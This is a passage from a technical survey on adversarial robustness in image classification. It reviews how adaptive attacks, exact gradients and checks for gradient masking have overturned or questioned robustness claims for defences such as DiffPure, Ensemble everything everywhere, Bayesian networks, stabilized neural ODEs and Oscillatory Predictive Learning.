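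Adding more noise hides the perturbation better but also erases image detail, which the diffusion model then has to generate. DiffPure classifies a single denoised copy of the image, so unlike denoised smoothing it has no certified radius.

### Obtaining the gradient

Every step of DiffPure is differentiable, so the chain rule gives an exact gradient. If the reverse process has N steps with Jacobian matrices J₁, …, J_N (each describes how a step's output depends on its input), the gradient with respect to the noisy image is

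J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ J_Nᵀ · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image. Each J comes from a full pass through a large network. Computing the product in the usual way means keeping every intermediate result of all N passes in memory.

The original evaluation avoided this with the adjoint method, which treats the reverse process as a differential equation and solves a second equation backwards to get the gradient. It needs little memory, but numerical errors can make the result differ from the gradient of the defence's actual computation. Chen and colleagues found the method insufficient for measuring robustness.

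The attack used gradient checkpointing, which stores only the image after each purification step. During the backward pass, it recomputes the intermediate results of one step at a time, uses them to compute the gradient, and discards them. The gradient is exact, but each step has to be run twice.

Randomness is a separate obstacle to attacking DiffPure, which draws new noise on every call. The attacker has to average gradients over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT). Chen and colleagues' measurements suggested using 640 draws. With 200 attack steps, this would require 128,000 forward and backward passes through the whole process for each image, so they used only ten draws and compensated with a large step size of 1/255. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, as reported with the two methods.

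| Evaluation | How the attack obtained gradients | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint method | 71.29 | 80.60 |
| Chen and colleagues, t* = 0.1 | Exact, average of 10 draws | 44.53 | 72.65 |
| Chen and colleagues, t* = 0.125 | Exact, average of 10 draws | 40.62 | 75.59 |

The better attack removed more than a third of the apparent ℓ∞ robustness and much less of the ℓ2 robustness. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 has a smaller ℓ2 norm than most ℓ∞ perturbations at 8/255, so the added noise masks it more easily. Ten draws are far fewer than 640, so the true values are probably even lower.

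DiffPure's new result, 44.53% under exact gradients, also affects how to interpret the figure for likelihood maximization. That method followed by an ordinary network scores 71.68% under BPDA, almost the same as DiffPure's 71.29% before anyone attacked it with exact gradients. The two purifiers work differently, and the one-step check is evidence in favour of likelihood maximization. But 71.68% and 44.53% are not directly comparable, because BPDA only approximates the gradient.

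### Natural images or randomness?

Purification can lower an attack's success rate in two ways. It may remove the perturbation by moving the image towards natural ones, which would help against any attack. Or it may make the gradients so noisy that the attack fails to find adversarial examples, which helps only until the attacker averages the gradients over enough random purification runs.

Chen and colleagues examined DiffPure's outputs for successful adversarial examples. The purified images always showed the original class, but enough of the perturbation survived to fool the ordinary classifier behind the purifier. Purification therefore moves images only part of the way towards natural ones, and the classifier is the weakest part of the system.

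To compare how random the defences were, they computed the gradient for the same image ten times and measured how well the results agreed. By this measure, DiffPure was more than 640 times as random as the diffusion classifier and about 16 times as random as likelihood maximization with an ordinary network. Randomness therefore contributes almost nothing to the plain diffusion classifier's 35.94%, but it probably accounts for some unknown part of DiffPure's 44.53%.

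The evidence on likelihood maximization is mixed. Each step originally averaged over all noise levels. Using a single random noise level instead made the method much faster and, to the surprise of Chen and colleagues, much more robust. They suggest that randomness helps the purifier escape local optima. But it could equally have made the attack less effective, because the purification path changes on every call.

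Fixing the random draws would separate the two effects. The purifier would still move images towards natural ones, but the attacker would face a deterministic function. Any robustness that remained under exact gradients would come from the movement, and the rest from the noise. Tramèr and colleagues did this for the deep Bayes classifier on MNIST, and the last 10% of its resistance disappeared. Chen and colleagues report no such test for DiffPure or for likelihood maximization.

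## Claims of robustness without adversarial training, tested again

DiffPure is one of many clean-only defences that rely on random draws. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed another in *Ensemble everything everywhere* and reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Those figures would make it comparable to the best adversarially trained networks. Zhang and colleagues then attacked it, dealing with one obstacle at a time, so their results show how much each obstacle contributed to the measured robustness.

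### Many resolutions and many layers

The defence gives a ResNet152, pre-trained on ImageNet, four versions of each image at once. It shrinks the 32 × 32 picture to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, enlarges the small versions back to full size and stacks all four, so every position has 12 colour values instead of three. It also adds random noise before and after enlarging, shifts each version by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The small involuntary movements of the human eye inspired the design.

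The defence then takes predictions from many layers of the network, using a separate linear classifier for each layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the final layer label a dog as a car, the features in earlier layers still mostly indicate a dog. An average over the layers would not make good use of this, because one layer with an extreme score can outweigh all the others. They therefore combine the layers with a rule called CrossMax:

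1. In each layer, subtract the highest class score from all the scores. The layer's top class now has a score of 0 and the others are negative.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, return the k-th highest score across layers. The released code uses k = 3. (When combining separate networks, CrossMax returns the median instead.)

Suppose there are three layers, k is 2, and an attack has fooled only layer C:

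| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Layer B | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer C | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Mean | 3 | 8 | 0.3 |
| CrossMax, with k = 2 | 0 | −2 | −3 |

The mean gives "dog" and CrossMax gives "cat". But CrossMax also removes much of the gradient. As long as two of the three layers rank "cat" first, the score for "cat" is exactly 0 and does not change with small changes in the image. The score for "dog" comes from layer A alone, so its gradient contains nothing about layers B and C. When another layer moves into second place, the gradient changes abruptly.

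In another experiment, they combined ten separately trained ResNet18 networks. At 6/255 on CIFAR-10, CrossMax gave 17 times the robust accuracy of an ordinary ensemble. However, they measured robustness with only the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, which follow the same incomplete gradients.

### From 61.8% to 10.9%

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its published code. Its accuracy was 88.9% on clean images and 61.8% under AutoAttack. The 72% came from larger models and longer training, and those models were not public.

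Before designing an attack, they checked the original evaluation. In their plots of the loss around an image, fixing the random draws removed most of the sharp spikes but left a local optimum where an attack could get stuck. Averaging over many draws smoothed the surface on a large scale but left small spikes.

They also ran the unit test by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one in only 60% of cases, so it is too weak to support a claim of high robustness.

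The table shows the accuracy that remained under each attack, in percent, on 100 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6 |
| The same, with EoT | 27.5 |
| The same, after further tuning | 11.3 |
| APGD with transfer, EoT and 1,000 steps | 13.8 |
| Best of both attacks for each image | 10.9 |

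Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps average out some of the randomness.

The transfer step produced the largest single drop in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple mean, so that every layer contributed to the gradient, and found that this copy was much easier to fool. This could have been because CrossMax provided the robustness or because it only masked the gradient. If it provided the robustness, adversarial examples computed on the copy should have failed on the complete defence, but they lowered its accuracy from 54.0% to 32.6%.

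Further tuning used up to 400 steps, up to 100 random draws per step, and a hinge loss instead of cross-entropy. The APGD attack also used a perturbation limit of 24/255 for the first 30% of the steps, 16/255 for the next 30%, and 8/255 for the rest, so the final images stayed within the threat model.

With only 100 images, the 10.9% accuracy has a sampling error of about six points either way, so the true accuracy under this attack could be 5% or 17%, but not 60%. On CIFAR-100, the best combination lowered accuracy to 13.6%, from 47.9% under AutoAttack. Ordinary networks have almost no robustness at this radius, so a small part of the claimed robustness may be real, but a better attack could lower these figures again.

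The work consisted of finding the right combination of existing techniques. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested whether language models can do such work on their own, and reported that the most successful one broke 21% of the real defences in the benchmark.

### Perturbations up to 20 times too large

The first version of the re-test reported almost no remaining robustness because of an error in the attack, as Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds and applied the limit of 8/255 in each round relative to the previous round's result instead of the original image. The perturbation reached about 30.5/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after 20. In one of Fort's examples it was 83/255, which is clearly visible. Zhang and colleagues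 acknowledged the error, and the results in the table come from the corrected attack.

Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence, which uses all 54 layers of the network, this time within the proper limit. More than 20% of its CIFAR-100 predictions remained correct. This preliminary figure does not conflict with the 13.6%, because the networks and attacks were different. Both figures are well below the 48% originally claimed.

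Fort thinks some of the successful attacks should not count as errors, because the perturbation also changes what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience an attacked image of a house, which the network labelled "road", and one of a sea, which it labelled "mountain". The audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the network. If this happened often, standard tests would understate the robustness of such a network.

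But two selected images are very weak evidence. CIFAR photographs are so small that some are ambiguous even without a perturbation, and a short list of answers makes agreement more likely. A proper test would show people a random sample of images before and after the attack and let them choose from all 100 classes. In the adversarial examples that Zhang and colleagues inspected, only some perturbations resembled the target class.

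### Why image-like gradients prove little

Fort and Lakshminarayanan based their work on the hypothesis that a model is robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret. When they started from a blank image and changed it without limit until their classifier labelled it "cat", the result had cat-like features. This seemed to be good evidence because it showed that an attack could make progress against the defence, and because adversarially trained networks often have the same property.

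However, an unlimited attack tests a different region from an attack limited to 8/255. Over a long path, the small spikes in the loss may average out and leave a useful overall direction, but an attack that must stay close to the photograph can get stuck between them. The loss plots are consistent with this explanation, because the averaged surface was smooth on a large scale but still rough near the photograph.

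How an attacker builds a perturbation can also make the perturbation look like an image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wrote perturbations as a sum of patterns at several resolutions, and this was enough to turn pre-trained classifiers and CLIP models into image generators without first making those models robust.

An earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients and only modest robustness under adaptive attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained some robustness by training a network to have edge-like gradients, but the evidence for it was the network's accuracy under AutoAttack, not the appearance of its gradients.

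### Reading the middle layers of an ordinary network

Earlier layers often retain the right answer when the last one is wrong. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, conclude from this that ordinary networks are more robust than people think. Their method leaves the weights of a trained ResNet-18 unchanged and adds a new decision rule:

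1. For every layer and class, average the features of the training images. The result is the class centre.
2. Compare a new image's features with the class centres, using the cosine of the angle between them as a measure of similarity.
3. If the highest combined similarity is at least 0.6855, treat the image as clean and use the network's normal answer.
4. Otherwise, treat it as adversarial. Let three middle layers each vote for the class with the closest centre.

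On CIFAR-10, this rule is 80.01% accurate on clean images and 46.1% accurate on adversarial examples with perturbations of up to 8/255. The network's normal output is 92.24% accurate on clean images and 4.9% on adversarial examples, and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 is 78.48% accurate on clean images and 50.74% on adversarial examples.

The attack was 20 steps of APGD against the network's normal output. Its loss did not reward changing the middle layers more than was needed to change that output, and it did not include the similarity threshold. It was therefore a transfer attack on the new decision rule, even though both rules use the same weights. The experiment shows that an attack on the last layer leaves useful information in earlier layers, but not that this information would survive an attack on those layers.

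The choice of layers also favoured the defence. Sun and colleagues measured how accurately each layer classified adversarial examples and kept the most accurate ones. They set the similarity threshold to separate clean from adversarial examples, so the rule was tuned to the attack used in the test.

An adaptive attacker can either fool the last layer while keeping the similarity above 0.6855, so that the rule accepts the wrong answer, or move the features of two middle layers towards the centre of a wrong class. The attacker can compute gradients for both goals because cosine similarity is a smooth function of the features. Ensemble everything everywhere also combined layers that usually disagree under attack, and it lost most of its measured robustness once the attack targeted all of them together, which suggests that an adaptive attack would work well here too.

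### Averaging over many networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Its prediction is the average of the class probabilities from several networks sampled from this distribution. If the sampled networks disagree, the prediction is uncertain. Several groups claimed that this averaging makes Bayesian networks robust, or that high uncertainty can be used to detect adversarial examples.

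Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the public code behind four such papers and found errors in every evaluation. Correcting the errors reduced accuracy under PGD from the originally reported 97.0% to 2.19% for MNIST networks whose weights were sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exact sampling method available. With an approximation that needs less computation, accuracy fell from a reported 93.8% to 0.07%.

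One familiar cause was that very large logits had reduced the gradient to zero for many images. The code also applied softmax twice. A Bayesian network outputs probabilities, but standard attack software takes logits as input and applies softmax to them. With ten classes, the second softmax receives numbers between 0 and 1, so it can never return a probability above 23%. The attacker's loss then always lies between 1.46 and 2.46, however confident the network is.

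A less obvious error concerned the order of averaging. The code averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, while the classifier averages their predictions. Suppose there are two classes and two networks, which give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The average is 0.455, so the attack has only just succeeded, and a small change could reverse it. The two methods give each network's logit lead a different weight:

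| Network | Probability p | Average of the losses: 1 − p | Loss of the average: proportional to p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

An attack that averages the losses directs nearly all its effort at the second network, which is already wrong. If it uses the loss of the average prediction instead, most of the effort goes to the first network, where a change still affects the answer. The usual EoT formula averages the losses, which suits a classifier that makes one random draw per prediction. For a classifier that averages predictions over many draws, Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the average prediction.

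They also trained their own Bayesian networks and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD, using ten draws of the weights at each step. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, three kinds of Bayesian ResNet-18 had between 4.2% and 5.3% robust accuracy, compared with 4.7% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Tests at smaller radii also showed no significant difference.

The three Bayesian networks appeared more robust than the ordinary network under a weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Their accuracy was 26% to 44%, compared with 24% for the ordinary network. This advantage disappeared when the attack took more steps.

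Uncertainty did not help detect the adversarial examples either. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected the most uncertain predictions first, which should raise accuracy on the remaining images if uncertainty is a useful detector. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over all rejection rates was only 20% to 23%, while rejecting images at random would have given about 50%. The networks' predictions were more confident on attacked images than on clean ones, even though this attack had not targeted uncertainty.

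Two of the four papers also argue theoretically that, with unlimited data, the average gradient at a natural image vanishes. Feng and colleagues do not dispute this argument. A vanishing gradient would stop an attack that relies on it, but a zero gradient at one point does not imply that the nearest misclassified image is far away.

### Networks that solve differential equations

A residual network adds a computed change f(x) to its current features x. This is one step of Euler's method for solving dx/dt = f(x). A neural ODE solves the equation with a numerical solver that may take many small steps.

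Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a neural ODE that should not amplify perturbations. It has two sets of features, x and z, which influence each other through the same weight matrix W with opposite signs:

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

Here σ is an increasing activation function and γ is a small damping factor. Without σ and γ, these equations only rotate the combined features, so a perturbation keeps its length. For the full equations, the paper proves a weaker kind of stability. For any limit on the change in the output, there is some radius within which input perturbations keep the change below that limit. The theorem does not specify the radius, so it does not establish robustness at 8/255.

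They used this design as the first layer of a WideResNet and trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images. The network had 71.20% accuracy against 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031. They then repeated the training with different solvers. Euler and RK4 take steps of fixed size, while DOPRI5 adapts its step size to the input. The table shows accuracies in percent.

| Network | Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
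|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilized | Euler | 94.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Stabilized | RK4 | 92.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Stabilized | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22 | 71.20 | 63.20 |
| Stabilized | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32 | 63.87 | 46.20 |
| Ordinary neural ODE | Euler | 87.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary neural ODE | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41 | 42.69 | 13.14 |

An adaptive solver estimates its error at every step, and if the estimate is above the tolerance, the solver rejects the step and tries a shorter one. Two nearly identical images can therefore lead to different sequences of steps if the estimate for one is just below the tolerance and the estimate for the other is just above it. The gradient at one image cannot be used to predict this change in the sequence.

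If stability caused the robustness, a more exact solution should preserve it. With DOPRI5, accuracy under attack was highest for the least exact solution, though two other adaptive solvers showed no consistent effect of the tolerance. With RK4, which is much more exact than Euler's method, accuracy under attack was zero. The ordinary neural ODE also seemed robust with an adaptive solver, although it lacks the stabilizing design. Huang and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes mainly from masked gradients. They also report that the adaptive solvers did not stop the Carlini–Wagner attack or SPSA, which needs no gradients.

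The zeros in the table come from separately trained networks, so they do not directly measure the robustness of the networks with adaptive solvers. A direct test would keep the weights of an adaptive network, compute adversarial examples with a fixed-step solver, and test them on the original network. This is the same strategy as removing CrossMax before an attack.

### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

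Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% robust accuracy as their main result for Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), which uses neither adversarial training nor purification. OPL combines an unusual network with training on unlabelled images.

The network is AKOrN, short for Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons, a 2025 design by Miyato and colleagues. It divides the features at each image position into groups of N numbers and rescales each group to length 1. Each group is an oscillator. With N = 2, an oscillator is a point on a circle, like the tip of a clock hand. The network updates every oscillator in small steps:

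1. Rotate it by a learned amount.
2. Add a push from the input image and from neighbouring oscillators. Only the part of the push perpendicular to the oscillator counts.
3. Rescale the result to length 1.

The default network has three layers, each with three of these updates. The initial directions are random, and each layer's output depends only on the oscillators' directions relative to one another. The idea is that if a perturbation disturbs a few oscillators, their neighbours can pull them back.

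Before learning the labels, the network trains with X-PhiNet, which teaches it to predict the features of one altered version of an image from those of another. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under the version of AutoAttack for randomized classifiers, with 20 draws per step.

| Network | Pre-training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 82.17 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | X-PhiNet | 82.04 | 0.17 |
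| AKOrN, N = 2 | None | 84.99 | 64.98 |
| AKOrN, N = 2 | X-PhiNet | 86.81 | 76.63 |
| AKOrN, N = 4 | X-PhiNet | 92.06 | 0.03 |

The 76.63% is an average over five separately trained networks, with a standard deviation of 0.76. Training took about 1/358 as much computation as it did for a leading adversarially trained network with a similar score, so the method would be very useful if the result held up.

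#### What its own tests indicate

Some of the developers' tests are encouraging. The network was 81.81% accurate under Square Attack, so this attack was weaker than the white-box attack, as it should be. PGD found more errors with more steps, reducing accuracy from 79.80% after ten steps to 76.10% after 100. The network was also more accurate than the others on images with random noise.

In a transfer test, Habibi and colleagues computed adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on OPL. Accuracy was 70.59%, lower than under the white-box attack, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. The developers acknowledge that 76.63% is not the worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it.

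An evaluator should count an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it. The white-box attack turned OPL's correct classifications into errors on about 10% of test images, and the transfer attack did so on about 16%. Combined robust accuracy is therefore between about 60.4%, if no image is vulnerable to both attacks, and 70.6%, if every image vulnerable to the white-box attack is also vulnerable to the transfer attack. The published figures don't determine where in this range it lies.

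Pre-training raises AKOrN's robust accuracy by 11.65 points under the white-box attack, but by only 3.54 points under the transfer attack, from 67.05% to 70.59%. Without pre-training, the white-box attack is the stronger of the two, as expected. Pre-training may therefore have made the gradients less useful to the white-box attack, in addition to any real improvement in robustness.

#### From two dimensions to four

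The number of dimensions of each oscillator, N, had the largest effect in these experiments. Increasing N from 2 to 4 raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but reduced robust accuracy to nearly zero. Six other training runs with N = 4 and different schedules had robust accuracies between 0.02% and 4.01%.

Habibi and colleagues suggest that oscillators on a circle have to move together, while in four dimensions a perturbation can avoid the pull of neighbouring oscillators. The rescaling step offers some support for this, because it cancels any change in an oscillator's length, which removes one of two directions when N = 2 but only one of four when N = 4. But removing half of the directions instead of a quarter does not obviously explain a drop from 77% to zero.

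Gradient masking would also explain the collapse, since the white-box attack may find useful gradients when N = 4 but not when N = 2. A network with N = 4 would be a good substitute model in a transfer attack. It has nearly the same design as OPL and is easy to attack, so its adversarial examples may transfer better than those from a ResNet-50. If they still failed, the case for real robustness at N = 2 would be stronger.

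#### The version without randomness

A variant of OPL that starts the oscillators from fixed directions has 85.25% clean accuracy and 76.81% robust accuracy, almost the same as the version with random directions. OPL therefore does not need random starting directions for its high score, and this distinguishes it from Ensemble everything everywhere.

But randomness is only one cause of masking, and the fixed version still passes the gradient through many rounds of rotation and rescaling. Its score apparently comes from the same two APGD attacks as the main result. The standard AutoAttack, which uses four attacks, could run on the fixed version without averaging over random draws, so this version is the best starting point for an independent test.

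In the same set of experiments, two runs with identical listed settings have robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, an unexplained difference. The list could contain a mistake, since the five main networks differed very little. If it doesn't, robustness depends on something missing from the listed settings.

### Smaller radii and weaker attacks

An easier test can also make a claim look stronger than it is. In *First Line of Defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025) change only the first layer of a network. They enlarge its filters from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 pixels, increase their number from 16 to 256, and then keep only the largest value in each 5 × 5 neighbourhood. In a ResNet20 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, these changes raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.41% to 55.14% and lower clean accuracy from 91.26% to 83.09%.

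The radius is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, so the 55.14% is evidence of robustness at a small radius and is not comparable with scores at 8/255. Suresh and colleagues compare it with an adversarially trained network that scores 36.47% at the same radius. That network is a weak baseline, because it was trained with single-step attacks at 8/255 and has only 70.31% clean accuracy. They say that on ImageNet the new layer does not provide robustness without adversarial training.

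Their PGD results also suggest a problem with that attack. On the modified ResNet20, 40 steps of PGD left 59.98% accuracy, slightly more than the 59.56% left by a single FGSM step. PGD was also weaker than FGSM on the modified VGG16 and EfficientNet. A well-tuned attack with many steps should do better than one step, so the AutoAttack figures are more reliable.

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, change the training instead, training a fully connected network one layer at a time. Each layer's loss keeps the ratio of distances between examples of different classes to distances between examples of the same class close to a chosen value slightly above 1. A second term rewards features from which a fixed random classifier can predict the label.

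The trained networks lose accuracy more slowly under attack than a network with ordinary training, and deeper layers are more robust than earlier ones. However, the main results cover only FGSM and random noise, on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. FGSM results are weak evidence of robustness, since one of the Bayesian networks had 43.85% accuracy under FGSM but only 5.18% under PGD. The activation function here is tanh, which becomes flat for large inputs, so vanishing gradients could also explain the results. PGD with rescaled logits and AutoAttack would be the natural next tests.

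The table lists all of these claims. Percentages are accuracies under attack, on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 unless it says otherwise.

| Claim | Proposed mechanism | First test | Re-test or stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble everything everywhere | Noisy copies at several resolutions, CrossMax over layers | About 72% under AutoAttack; 61.8% with the public code | 10.9% under adaptive attacks |
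| Feature paths in a ResNet-18 | Votes by middle layers | 46.1% under APGD on the normal output | Needed: an attack on the middle layers and the threshold |
| Bayesian networks (MNIST) | Averaging over many sets of weights | 97.0% under PGD | 2.19% after correction of the code |
| Stabilized neural ODE | Dynamics that do not amplify perturbations | 71.20% under 20 steps of PGD | 63.20% under 1,000 steps; 0% for networks with fixed-step solvers |
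| Oscillatory Predictive Learning | Coupled oscillators and predictive pre-training | 76.63% under AutoAttack for random classifiers | 70.59% under the developers' transfer attack |
| Robust first layer | Large filters and local maxima | 55.14% under AutoAttack at 1/255 | Needed: AutoAttack at several larger radii |
| Geometry-aware training | Controlled distances between classes in every layer | Slower loss of accuracy under FGSM and noise | Needed: PGD with rescaled logits, and AutoAttack |
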